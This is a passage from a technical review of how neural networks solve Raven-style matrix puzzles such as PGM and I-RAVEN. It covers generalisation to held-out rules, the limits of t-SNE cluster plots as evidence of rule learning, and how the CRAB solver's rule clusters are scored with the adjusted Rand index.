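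DRNet's 48.8% on held-out triples is harder to interpret, because a test puzzle can also contain familiar triples, which a network could use to eliminate candidates. The average PGM puzzle has 1.37 rules, so at least 63% of puzzles have exactly one, and a network can't eliminate candidates this way when the only rule is new. If the test set has the same mix, a network that guessed on those puzzles and solved all the rest would score about 45%. DRNet and PoNG both score slightly above that. The margin is too small to prove that they induced the new rules, though, because puzzles with several rules are more likely to include a held-out triple and are probably more common in this test set.

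Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci write in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (November 2026) that networks scoring near the maximum on the neutral split fall close to chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes. This is accurate for shape colour, where the best of the networks listed in 2025 scored 16.9%. It slightly overstates the drop on extrapolation, where Slot-Abstractor reached 39.3%, about three times chance.

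Slot-Abstractor's design may be the reason. Its later layers work on relations between objects rather than on the objects' own vectors, and Eren and colleagues explain that this kind of restriction helps a network apply a learned relation to unfamiliar objects. The network might then still recognize "larger than the last one" when the scale changes. The design did not help with new pairings of relation and attribute, since Slot-Abstractor scored only 20.4% on held-out triples.

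### Removing a rule from I-RAVEN

When PGM holds out triples, every relation still occurs somewhere in training. Li went further and removed whole relations from I-RAVEN's training data. Besides the training set without progressions, Li made one without progressions or arithmetic, leaving only the constant and distribute-three rules. Li trained the text transformer and two image networks, CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network, from scratch on each set. The table shows their average accuracy over the seven layouts.

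| Network | One rule removed: familiar rules | One rule removed: omitted rule | Two removed: familiar rules | Two removed: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.62% | 47.00% | 93.42% | 31.47% |
| CoPINet | 58.45% | 30.29% | 72.75% | 16.13% |
| Dual-Contrast Network | 56.91% | 36.43% | 77.43% | 23.93% |

The image networks did better on familiar rules when there were fewer of them, and Li suggests this is because they had fewer combinations to learn. Their results are weaker evidence about induction than the transformer's, because a network that solves only 58% of puzzles with familiar rules can fail on an omitted rule for many reasons.

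Li concludes that current networks depend more on memorising patterns than on abstract reasoning. The transformer's errors suggest a milder conclusion, at least on puzzles with a single central shape. Li's format describes a shape with eight numbers, four for its position and frame and one each for type, size, colour and angle. If one attribute follows a progression, and the transformer gets that value wrong but applies the familiar rules correctly to everything else, seven of the eight numbers (87.5%) will be right. But it will choose the correct candidate only half the time, because the other attributes narrow I-RAVEN's candidates to two and it has to guess between them.

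The transformer's scores were close to both figures. It chose the right candidate 45.31% of the time. Li reports 96.88% accuracy for individual symbols, which is probably a typo for 86.88%, because the error rate for the same puzzles is 0.131, and accuracy and error rate add up to one for the other six layouts. A few of the test puzzles may have had progressions on two attributes, which would leave four candidates and bring the average below 50%.

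The results with two rules removed from training fit the same explanation. On single shapes, the transformer got 82.03% of the symbols right, or about one and a half errors in eight. It chose the right candidate 33.89% of the time. This accuracy falls between the 50% expected with one unknown attribute and the 25% expected with two.

Li describes the test puzzles as containing only the omitted rule, which is a difficulty for this account. If every attribute in them followed a progression, the transformer would have no familiar rules to use, and its score of 47% would be hard to explain without some induction.

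On either reading, failure on an omitted rule does not show memorisation. A network that had learned every trained rule perfectly would also fail, so Li's test is evidence about whether a network can induce new rules rather than apply known ones. The transformer's score of 92.62% on familiar rules is better evidence about whether it applies them, and it counts against the transformer having memorised individual puzzles.

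Li could still be right that the transformer used a shortcut, particularly with two rules removed. Under the constant and distribute-three rules, the right value for every attribute already appears somewhere in the matrix, so a network could learn to copy values from the context panels. Copying would fail on a progression that begins 5, 6 if the 7 it needs appears nowhere else in the matrix. Researchers could check for this shortcut by comparing the network's accuracy on progressions whose answer value already appears in the matrix with its accuracy on those whose answer value does not.

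Li's stricter standard is also defensible, because people who take Raven's test don't learn the rules beforehand. Working out the rules is a large part of what the test measures, so a network that needs every rule in its training set is doing a different task.

### Moving a familiar rule to a new attribute

Researchers can test how well a network has learned a rule by training it on that rule and then testing it on puzzles that use the rule in an unfamiliar setting. A-I-RAVEN, a variant of I-RAVEN, does this by applying the rule to a different attribute. Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested PoNG and 13 other networks on it. In its colour test, colour is constant in every training puzzle but follows one of the other rules in the test puzzles. The networks have trained on those rules, but only with other attributes. I-RAVEN-X, another variant, enlarges the range of values instead.

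PoNG scored 95.9% on ordinary I-RAVEN. When one attribute behaved differently in testing than in training, it scored 80.3% for colour, 79.3% for position, 73.5% for size and 59.4% for type. If the answer choices have the same structure as I-RAVEN's, a network could score at least 50% by using the other rules to eliminate answers and then guessing the changed attribute. PoNG must therefore have transferred something about colour, but its score for type is close to what elimination would give. When two attributes changed together, it scored between 32.1% and 44.7%, compared with at least 25% for elimination alone.

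Rule labels helped here too. Without them, PoNG scored 8.2 points lower on colour, 10.3 lower on type and 16.2 lower on ordinary I-RAVEN. PoNG uses the longer rule label, which had already outperformed the compressed one on a version of RAVEN.

Results on visual analogies are more encouraging. In a dataset that Hill and colleagues released in 2019, the top row shows a relation in one domain, such as the type of shapes, and the solver must complete the bottom row with the same relation in another domain, such as the type of lines. The solver chooses from four candidates, so chance is 25%. PoNG scored 81% when the new domain was shape colour and 78% when it was line type. On PGM, with the same two attributes held out, it scored 12.6% and 16.9%.

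The top row of an analogy problem shows the relation, so the solver only has to apply it to the unfamiliar domain, whereas in PGM the network has to notice a pattern in an attribute that never mattered during training. PoNG's low scores on PGM therefore don't mean that networks of its kind cannot apply a relation to shape colour.

### Testing one concept in many forms

In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argue that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts. A random test set is a poor test of this because its puzzles come from the same generator as the training set. Odouard and Mitchell propose choosing a concept that a system appears to have learned and writing many new problems about it by hand.

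They tried this first on two datasets, RAVEN and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how each first grid becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. They took a program that had come second in a public ARC competition by solving 19% of the hidden tasks, and picked tasks it had solved. It then solved four of 14 new tasks about "top and bottom" (29%) and one of 12 about "boundary" (8%). Because there were so few tasks, they offer these results only as an illustration. The program is also from an earlier period. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, report 98.33% on the public tasks of ARC's successor, using a language model that writes each rule as a program and revises it.

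In a larger experiment on RAVEN, Odouard and Mitchell trained SCL and MRNet, a relation network that works at several image scales, on 30,000 puzzles from five of the seven layouts. They used the original RAVEN because both networks score each candidate answer separately and cannot count attributes across the answer set. They then wrote 210 problems in which something stays the same and 80 in which something increases or decreases.

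| Network | Ordinary RAVEN test | Sameness problems | Progression problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Both networks lost at least 21 points on each concept. The drops are too large to be due to chance, even with 80 problems, although problems written as variations on one idea are not independent.

In the sample problems, both networks chose correctly when every attribute stayed the same along a row and when only colour did, but failed when number and shape did. MRNet could follow a progression in the number of sides when there was one figure, but not when there were several figures in different positions. Neither network solved the sample in which the number of objects changed, although number is one of the attributes RAVEN's rules govern. A person who understood "one more each time" would be expected to apply it in all of these progressions.

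Some of the problems, however, test more than a trained concept. In one, the inner shape in every panel matches the outer shape. RAVEN has no such rule, because its sameness rule applies along a row, not within a panel. A network that fails on this problem has failed to induce a new relation, much as Li's transformer did. The problem in which only colour stays constant differs from RAVEN in another way. In RAVEN, type, size and colour always follow some rule, so a network trained on it has not been trained to ignore one of them when it varies freely.

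Odouard and Mitchell wrote the problems to be fairly easy for people but had not yet tested people on them. Without human scores or a breakdown by type of variation, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from a narrow grasp of the concept and how much from unfamiliar distractions.

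## Looking for clusters of puzzles that share a rule

In the experiments so far, researchers judge a network by its answers, but they can also examine the vectors inside it. If the network works out the rules, its vectors might cluster by rule, with size-progression puzzles in one cluster and colour-progression puzzles in another.

*A Unified View of Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024) looked for such clusters in 13 networks and concluded that the networks had learned to identify the rules and did not rely on shortcuts. Three of the networks are a problem for this conclusion because they formed clear clusters but did no better than chance at choosing the answers.

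### Drawing the puzzle as one image

Most networks for matrix puzzles receive the panels as separate images, and their design already distinguishes the matrix from the candidate answers. Małkiński and Mańdziuk instead drew each puzzle as a single picture, with the matrix at the top, a question mark in the empty cell, and the labelled candidates underneath. The network has to learn that the picture contains panels and that the lower ones are possible answers.

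This let Małkiński and Mańdziuk test ordinary image-recognition networks, which did poorly. Large networks rarely beat chance on any dataset, so the main experiments used 12 smaller ones. The researchers also made some puzzles easier by randomly deleting wrong answers until two or four candidates remained. On I-RAVEN with all eight candidates, every network scored between 12.5% and 13.1%. The cluster plots come from puzzles with two candidates, where chance is 50%.

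The thirteenth network was their own design, the Unified Model for Abstract Visual Reasoning (UMAVR). It processes a puzzle in four steps:

1. Four convolutional layers, which detect small visual features, shrink the picture to a grid of vectors with 128 numbers each. The grid is 27 by 25 in their example.
2. Four more layers pass information between neighbouring vectors and along the rows and columns of the grid, so that the network can compare distant panels.
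3. The network averages all the vectors in the grid into one vector of 128 numbers, the puzzle's embedding.
4. A linear layer turns the embedding into one score for each candidate.

UMAVR scored highest of the 13 networks on I-RAVEN, with 95.6% with two candidates and 89.4% with four. No other network scored above 29.4% with four candidates.

For PGM and I-RAVEN, training included an auxiliary rule loss, which used the longer type of rule label. A small classifier, with 50 outputs for PGM and 40 for I-RAVEN, predicted the puzzle's rules from the same averaged embedding that the answer layer received. This loss pushed the embedding to contain information about the rules as well as the answer.

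### How t-SNE turns vectors into a plot

Nobody can look at points in 128 dimensions, so Małkiński and Mańdziuk used t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) to draw them in two. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed the method to keep similar points close together. It first converts distances into probabilities. If d_ij is the distance between points i and j, the probability that i would pick j as a neighbour is

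p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

where the sum runs over every point k other than i. The width σ_i sets how far the neighbourhood of point i extends. The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts σ_i separately for each point to match it. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points, which gives one value, p_ij, for each pair.

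Next, the program places the points on a flat map and calculates a similar value, q_ij, from the distances there. On the map, similarity is proportional to 1 / (1 + D_ij²), where D_ij is the distance between two points. The program moves the points to reduce the mismatch

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

Close neighbours have a large p_ij, so placing them far apart increases the loss much more than placing two unrelated points close together. The map therefore preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances.

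The two similarity formulas also stretch the gaps between groups. The exponential in the first formula falls to a half at a distance of 1.18σ and to a hundredth at 3.03σ, 2.6 times as far. On the map, similarity falls to a half at a distance of 1 and to a hundredth at about 10, so a moderate difference in distance can become a wide gap. Van der Maaten and Hinton did this deliberately, because a flat map has too little room for all the points that are moderately far apart in many dimensions. For example, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a flat map.

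*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) applies t-SNE to two simple clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the plot shows them at about the same size. This happens because t-SNE scales the distances around each point by σ_i, which is larger where the points are sparse. A tight cluster in a t-SNE plot of puzzles is therefore not evidence that the network represents those puzzles especially consistently.

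Distances between clusters can mislead too. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this arrangement well, but lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well. So the clusters for number and position can be far apart in a plot even if the network doesn't treat those rules as very different.

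t-SNE can even make weak clusters look strong. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the same plot can come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation. The reason is visible in the formula for p(j|i). Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and every term of the bottom by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels out.

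They measure separation with the silhouette score, which for one point is

S = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 indicates strong separation, and a score near 0 indicates almost none. Suppose every distance is 1 within two large clusters and 3 between them. Each point then scores (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The score drops to 0.04, but t-SNE can draw the same plot.

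This construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, so it is guaranteed to work in UMAVR's 128 dimensions only for up to 129 points. Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from datasets with very different degrees of separation after reducing the number of dimensions, but the match was no longer exact.

The construction does preserve the order of distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. A t-SNE plot can therefore be reasonable evidence that a puzzle's nearest neighbours share its rule, but it is poor evidence of how far apart the groups are. After reviewing 136 papers, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that t-SNE is suitable for finding clusters but not for judging how well colour-coded classes separate. Małkiński and Mańdziuk used it for the second purpose.

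### The case for rule learning

Małkiński and Mańdziuk plotted only part of each test set. From PGM they used puzzles with two candidates and a single rule, which had to apply to shapes. From I-RAVEN they used puzzles with two candidates and one central shape, in which every attribute but one followed the constant rule. These restrictions make the plots easier to read, because each puzzle has only one rule to colour it by. However, the plots don't show what the embeddings look like when a network has to handle several changing attributes at once.

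The PGM plots partly support their argument. The table groups the networks by the clusters that Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe and gives accuracy on PGM puzzles with two candidate answers.

| Networks | Accuracy | Attributes with visible clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Two ConvNext networks | 50.0% | none |
| UMAVR and eight others | 72.7–85.7% | generally number and position |
| Two MLP-Mixer networks | 88.8% and 90.1% | number, position and colour |

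On I-RAVEN, the researchers point to three networks whose clusters get clearer as accuracy rises: TinyViT-5M (83.5%), ViP-Nano (88.3%) and UMAVR (95.6%). They also plotted the visual analogies that Hill and colleagues released in 2019. All 13 networks scored at least 93.9% on the analogies with two candidate answers, and their clusters were of similar quality.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk infer from this pattern that the networks identify abstract rules "instead of relying on visual shortcuts or dataset biases". Their appendix says this is true "at least to some extent" for PGM, but the main text of the published version of *A Unified View of Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems* (2025) makes the claim without that qualification.

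The clusters are some evidence that the network learned the rules, because a network that only counted attributes among the candidates could do so without grouping puzzles by rule. The clusters also match the colours, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the plotting method. Wattenberg and colleagues found that t-SNE can show distinct clumps in random noise when the perplexity is very low, but such clumps would mix puzzles with different rules.

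The accuracies are less impressive than they look, however, because choosing between only two candidates makes elimination easy. In I-RAVEN, the candidates differ in three attributes, and for each one, four of the seven wrong answers have the wrong value. A network that could apply the rule for only one attribute would reject the remaining wrong answer with probability 4/7 and guess otherwise, scoring 4/7 + 3/14, or 78.6%. With two rules, it would score 92.9%. TinyViT-5M and ViP-Nano both score between these figures, so they may have learned the rules for some attributes and not others.

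The accuracies on PGM also seem to depend partly on luck in training. MaxViT-Pico, a small vision transformer, scored 85.7% with two candidates but 97.1% with four, although four should be harder. ViP-Nano scored 77.6% with two, 46.3% with four and 81.7% with eight. Linking cluster quality to accuracy is harder when accuracy varies this much for other reasons.

Good performance on PGM doesn't seem to require clear clusters either. MaxViT-Pico scored 85.7%, as would a network that solved 71% of the puzzles and guessed the rest. Number and position appear in only five of PGM's 29 rule triples, and lines in another nine. If all the triples are about equally common and most puzzles have one rule, a network that could solve only puzzles about number, position or lines would solve about half of the test set. MaxViT-Pico probably also solved many puzzles about the size, type or colour of shapes,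 even though its plot has no clear clusters for them.

Missing clusters in a t-SNE plot are weak evidence that the data has none. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found that t-SNE failed to show clear clusters in several datasets, even when they changed the perplexity. The ConvNext networks' chance scores on PGM suggest that they may have had no rule clusters, but the plots alone cannot establish that.

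### Clear clusters, chance answers

The strongest evidence against the inference is in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's own appendix. On I-RAVEN with two candidates, ResNet-18 (50.0%), ResNet-50 (50.2%) and MaxViT-Pico (50.1%) scored no better than chance, yet all three formed distinct rule clusters. Małkiński and Mańdziuk write that these networks had learned to identify the rules almost perfectly but had failed to apply them.

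The researchers attribute this to one task being harder than the other. A network can identify a rule by comparing the first two rows. To choose an answer, it also has to examine the third row, work out what is missing and find it among the candidates. For example, sizes of 1, 2, 3 in the first row and 3, 4, 5 in the second are enough to identify a progression, but not to choose between candidates A and B.

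The explanation is plausible, but it undermines the general argument. The three networks encode rules without using them to choose an answer. If that can happen, finding rule clusters in the other networks doesn't show how they choose their answers.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk also trained the three networks without the auxiliary rule loss, which was worth checking because other groups had found that the loss could lower accuracy on RAVEN. Accuracy stayed at chance, so the loss was not what prevented the networks from solving the puzzles. This does not establish where the clusters came from. That would require comparing the plots with and without the loss, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk report only accuracy for the runs without it.

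After training on PGM first, ResNet-18 reached 78.7% on the same I-RAVEN task, ResNet-50 reached 71.2% and MaxViT-Pico reached 83.7%. Networks with these designs could therefore solve many of the puzzles, but they had not learned to do so from I-RAVEN's 42,000 training examples alone.

UMAVR was similarly fragile. With four candidate answers, it scored 89.4% when its second stage had four layers, but only at chance level with two or eight. This suggests that during training a network either learns to choose answers or makes almost no progress at it, and that it can learn to identify the rules either way.

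Training on PGM raised MaxViT-Pico's accuracy from 50.1% to 83.7%. Researchers could plot its embeddings for the same I-RAVEN puzzles before and after this improvement. If the clusters were equally clear in both plots, their clarity would have little to do with the model's ability to solve the puzzles.

### Clusters that come from the labels

The simplest explanation for the clusters is the auxiliary rule loss. The rule classifier has only two layers, and its only input is the embedding. Classification is easier if puzzles with the same label have similar embeddings and puzzles with different labels do not. Training with this loss should therefore produce rule clusters even in a network that never learns to choose an answer.

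Training on answers alone doesn't encourage the embedding to group puzzles by rule. If each puzzle has two candidate answers, A and B, the embedding only needs to encode which one is correct. A network that solves every puzzle could therefore have one cluster for answer A and another for answer B, each containing a mixture of rules. It might work out the rule in earlier layers and discard it before the embedding.

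The labels could also explain why clearer clusters tend to go with higher accuracy. A network that perceives shapes better, or trains more successfully, should do better at both tasks. Accuracy and cluster quality would then rise together even if the network did not use the rule clusters.

The direct control is to train the network without the rule labels and plot the embeddings again. Any clusters that remained would have to come from the puzzles themselves or from what the network learned in order to answer them. This test would be most informative for UMAVR, if it can still solve I-RAVEN without the labels.

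Some evidence suggests that rule clusters can form without rule labels. In *Learning Visual Abstract Reasoning through Dual-Stream Networks*, Zhao, Xu and Si (2024) trained DRNet, the network with two image encoders, on answers only. For each candidate, DRNet combines the eight context panels and the candidate into a vector of 1,024 numbers, then turns that vector into a score. Zhao and colleagues treat the correct candidate's vector as a representation of the rule, and report that these vectors cluster by rule category. DRNet scores 97.6% on I-RAVEN.

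DRNet's clusters are better evidence than UMAVR's, because the labels cannot have produced them. They don't settle the question for UMAVR, which has a different design and receives the puzzle as one picture. DRNet's clusters could also reflect differences in how the puzzles look.

### Attributes, relations and appearances

The clusters on PGM are also less specific than individual rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe clusters of puzzles about number or position, but not separate clusters for XOR, OR and the other relations. The key to the published plot lists attributes and relations separately, and the text links the colours to attributes, with green for number and yellow for colour.

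To solve a puzzle, a network needs the relation, such as OR or XOR, as well as the attribute it applies to. Suppose the first panel in a row has shapes at the top left and in the centre, and the second has shapes in the centre and at the bottom right. Under OR, the third panel has shapes in all three places. Under XOR, the centre is empty. A network that represents only that the rule concerns position cannot determine which of these panels is correct. Researchers could test whether a network also represents the relation by taking the puzzles about a single attribute and checking whether they cluster by relation.

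Even clusters that did divide by relation might reflect how the puzzles look. In the I-RAVEN plots, only one attribute changes along each row, apart from random rotation. If it is colour, the shades vary but the outlines do not, and if it is size, the area of the shape varies. A network could separate these puzzles by detecting which attribute varies, without working out how it changes along the row.

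Relations can also produce visible differences between puzzles. With a distribute-three rule on size, the context has only three different sizes, while the size progression in the worked puzzle has five. Counting the sizes would often be enough to tell the two rules apart without comparing rows.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk's account of the PGM plots fits this explanation, because the clusters appear mainly where simple visual features could produce them. None of the networks clearly separated puzzles about size from puzzles about type. They suggest that a network may need to take in a larger part of the image to recognise these attributes, whereas it can recognise colour, number and position from low-level features.

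One control is an untrained network. Its weights are random, but its embedding still depends on the picture, so puzzles that look alike may end up close together. If an untrained UMAVR produced the same clusters as the trained one, the clusters would not be evidence of learning. The failed ConvNext networks can't serve as this control because they have a different design, and training may have removed visual information that their embeddings contained at the start.

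A stricter control is to match the appearance of puzzles that have different rules. The two matrices below, where the numbers are sizes, show that this is possible.

| Row | Constant | Distribute three |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Middle | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 2, ? | 3, 1, ? |

Both puzzles have the same eight context panels in a different order, and the answer to both is 2, so they can have the same candidates. The amount of grey and the number of different sizes are therefore identical. If a network's embeddings still separated many pairs like this, the network would have to be using the arrangement of the panels, which distinguishes the two rules.

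None of these controls would rule out a shortcut in choosing the answer, because a network could identify the rules and also use a shortcut. The context-blind test checks for a shortcut more directly, and drawing the puzzle as one picture makes the test easy to run. Researchers would only have to blank out the matrix, retrain the network and see whether it still beat chance. The test would be particularly useful for PGM, whose candidate answers contain a weak clue to the correct one.

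### Measuring the clusters and testing their use

Małkiński and Mańdziuk judged the clusters by eye, so they did not quantify their claim that cluster quality correlates with accuracy. They could have calculated a silhouette score for each network from the original embeddings rather than the plotted positions, since t-SNE can exaggerate the separation between clusters. They could then have measured the correlation across the 13 networks on each dataset, including the two ResNets and MaxViT-Pico. Another option was the adjusted Rand index, which measures the agreement between two groupings. Shi and colleagues had already applied it to rule clusters in 2023.

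The score would need a baseline, because even an untrained network might score above zero. It would also help to report the rule classifier's accuracy, which would directly measure how well the networks identified the rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk cite the plots as evidence that the three networks that performed at chance identified the rules almost perfectly.

A high score would not show whether the network uses the rule to choose its answer. In UMAVR, the position of a rule cluster cannot help the network choose correctly. The answer layer computes a score for each of the two candidates, A and B, by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight and adding up the results. The average embedding of all size-progression puzzles, for example, contributes the same amount to A's score in every one of them, whether A is right or wrong. At most, it could make the network favour A for one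 rule and B for another, which doesn't help if the correct answer is equally often A or B.

If UMAVR uses the rule, it must do so in an earlier layer, where it can combine the rule with the bottom row and the candidates. To test this, researchers would have to change the rule information in that layer and check whether the answer changes with it.

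## Scoring rule clusters learned without labels

Shi and colleagues trained a network called CRAB (Concept-changing Rule ABstraction) without rule labels, then measured how well its clusters matched the rules. CRAB is a generative solver trained without wrong answers, so it cannot learn to choose an answer by counting attributes among the candidates. It chose the right answer to 94.7% of puzzles in RAVEN and 95.9% in I-RAVEN, but its clusters matched the rules only moderately well. The two ResNets and MaxViT-Pico formed clear clusters but answered at chance level.

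### How CRAB fills in a panel

In training, CRAB receives a complete matrix with one panel hidden at random and tries to draw the hidden panel. The worked puzzle, with sizes 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 3, 4, 5 in the middle and 2, 3 in the bottom row, would go through four steps:

1. **Encoding:** An image network turns each visible panel into several separate vectors of 32 numbers, which Shi and colleagues call concepts. They choose how many concepts there are, from four for a single shape to ten for a 3×3 grid, but not what each one represents. Ideally, one concept would represent size and another would represent type.
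2. **Inferring a rule:** For each concept, a separate network compares the visible panels in pairs and summarises the comparisons in a rule vector of just two numbers. For the size concept, this vector could come to stand for "up by one".
3. **Predicting:** A third network arranges the concept's vectors in a 3×3 grid with zeros in the empty place, attaches a copy of the rule vector to every cell, and passes the grid through four convolutional layers. The output is the predicted concept for the missing panel, which here should represent size 4.
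4. **Drawing:** A decoder turns all the predicted concepts into a picture.

In a test, CRAB also encodes the eight candidates and picks the one whose concepts are closest to its prediction.

Training maximises

L_r − β_r·R_r − β_t·R_t − β_cls·R_cls.

The first term, L_r, rewards an accurate picture. R_t penalises differences between the predicted concepts and those the encoder extracts from the real missing panel. R_r penalises differences between the rule vector inferred from the visible panels and the one inferred from all nine panels. The last term, R_cls, encourages the rule vectors to form clusters.

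To find the clusters, Shi and colleagues take the rule vectors for one concept from a batch of puzzles and fit a mixture of four Gaussians to them:

p(r) = Σ_k w_k N(r; μ_k, Σ_k), with k from 1 to 4.

The researchers fit a mixture of Gaussians to the puzzles' rule vectors. Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own centre μ_k, spread Σ_k and share of the puzzles w_k. They then hold the mixture fixed and train the networks on more batches, while R_cls pulls the rule vectors towards the clouds, and repeat the two steps. Each puzzle belongs to the cloud most likely to have produced its rule vector.

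The mixture pulls only weakly on the rule vectors, since β_cls is 0.00001 and the other two weights are between 3 and 10. The prediction task therefore probably affects their arrangement more than the mixture does. The number of clusters does more to favor a match with RAVEN's rules. CRAB never receives a label, but it has four clusters and RAVEN has four kinds of rule, so each kind can have its own cluster.

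### The adjusted Rand index

Shi and colleagues compare CRAB's clusters with RAVEN's rule labels using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which works by counting pairs of puzzles. Suppose there are N pairs in total, of which S share a rule, C share a cluster, and B share both. The formula, rearranged from the one given by Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, is

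ARI = (B − SC/N) / ((S + C)/2 − SC/N).

SC/N is the average number of pairs that would share both a rule and a cluster if the puzzles were shuffled randomly between clusters of the same sizes. Subtracting it gives random clusters an average score of 0. Clusters that match the rules exactly score 1, and clusters that match them less well than chance score below 0.

Take six progression puzzles and six constant puzzles. A network puts the constant puzzles in one cluster but divides the progressions into three that increase and three that decrease. Twelve puzzles make 66 pairs. Each rule has six puzzles, which make 15 pairs, so S is 30. The clusters contain 15, 3 and 3 pairs, so C is 21. Every pair in the same cluster also shares a rule, so B is 21 as well. SC/N is 30 × 21 / 66, or 9.55, and

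ARI = (21 − 9.55) / (25.5 − 9.55) ≈ 0.72.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is well below 1 even though no cluster mixes rules. Examples of the same rule are split across clusters by a real difference that the labels leave out, and this lowers the ARI just as an error would.

A network that makes a plain mistake can get a similar score. Suppose it forms only two clusters and puts one constant puzzle with the six progressions. S is still 30, C is 31 and B is 25, so the ARI is 0.66.

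Other measures separate the two cases. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains only one rule, and completeness is high when each rule stays in one cluster. In the formula for homogeneity, H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

homogeneity = 1 − H(rule | cluster) / H(rule).

Completeness swaps the rule and the cluster. Another option is to count how many puzzles would have to change cluster to match the labels.

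| Clusters | ARI | Homogeneity | Completeness | Puzzles to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressions split three and three | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3 of 12 |
| One constant puzzle among the progressions | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1 of 12 |

The split gets a higher ARI, but the mistake requires moving fewer puzzles. Homogeneity shows the difference most clearly. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) uses homogeneity as the main score in a comparable situation, because malware families often divide into real sub-families, and extra clusters are not errors when they do.

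Chacón (2019), in *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance*, warns that middling ARI values are hard to interpret. For example, it is hard to say what a score of 0.78 means, or whether 0.82 for one pair of groupings indicates better agreement than 0.73 for another, because the correction for chance differs between pairs. Scores near 0 or 1 are easier to interpret.

### CRAB's clusters and answers

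Shi and colleagues trained a separate CRAB for each of RAVEN's seven layouts. The table gives the ARI for each attribute, followed by answer accuracy. The ARI is an average over both parts when a picture has two.

| Layout | Type | Size | Colour | Number/position | Accuracy, RAVEN | Accuracy, I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shape | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.99 | – | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| Two side by side | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.59 | – | 93.9% | 96.7% |
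| One above the other | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.80 | – | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| One inside the other | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.99 | – | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| Grid inside a shape | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| 2×2 grid | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| 3×3 grid | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 90.2% | 91.1% |

The average ARI is 0.58. Shi and colleagues report averages of 0.85 for colour, 0.79 for size, 0.38 for type and 0.23 for number and position. The 0.79 is probably a mistake, because the seven size scores average 0.70.

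The answers are much better than those of other networks trained without labels or wrong answers. The next best, a transformer that also predicts the missing panel, averaged 59.8% on RAVEN and 73.5% on I-RAVEN. PrAE, a solver with built-in symbolic logic, scored 83.3% on RAVEN when its training included rule labels, but 13.6% without them.

Shi and colleagues tested the same trained CRAB networks on I-RAVEN's new candidates without retraining them. CRAB's accuracy rose slightly, as expected of a solver that doesn't count attributes among the candidates. CRAB could still have learned to count values across the matrix in distribute-three puzzles, because that shortcut works wherever the hidden panel is.

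The results for the three grid layouts come from easier puzzles. Shi and colleagues removed the random variation in the rotation and colour of shapes in a grid, because that variation gives a puzzle many valid answers and makes the missing panel impossible to predict exactly. *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2024), a later paper on a solver called RAISE, reports that the same change raised the transformer's accuracy on the 2×2 grid from 14.7% to 73.3%. But CRAB's high average doesn't depend on the easier puzzles, since it averaged 95.1% on RAVEN and 97.6% on I-RAVEN on the four layouts without grids.

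Shi and colleagues also matched concepts to attributes in a way that favors high cluster scores. CRAB doesn't name its concepts, so they computed the ARI between every concept's clusters and every attribute's rules, then kept the highest score for each attribute. If they had chosen the concepts without using the rule labels, the scores would have been the same or lower.

This probably makes little difference when the clusters contain no information. Each layout has 2,000 test puzzles, and random groupings of that many would nearly all score within a few thousandths of zero, so even the best of ten would be close to zero. The 0.004 for type on the 2×2 grid is the best score among eight concepts, so none of them grouped the puzzles by the rule for type to any useful extent.

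CRAB still answered 95.8% of those puzzles correctly on RAVEN. Across the seven layouts, average ARI had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.07 on RAVEN and 0.01 on I-RAVEN). Seven layouts are too few to rule out a connection, but these results provide no evidence that better rule clusters led to better answers.

### Rules that divide into smaller rules

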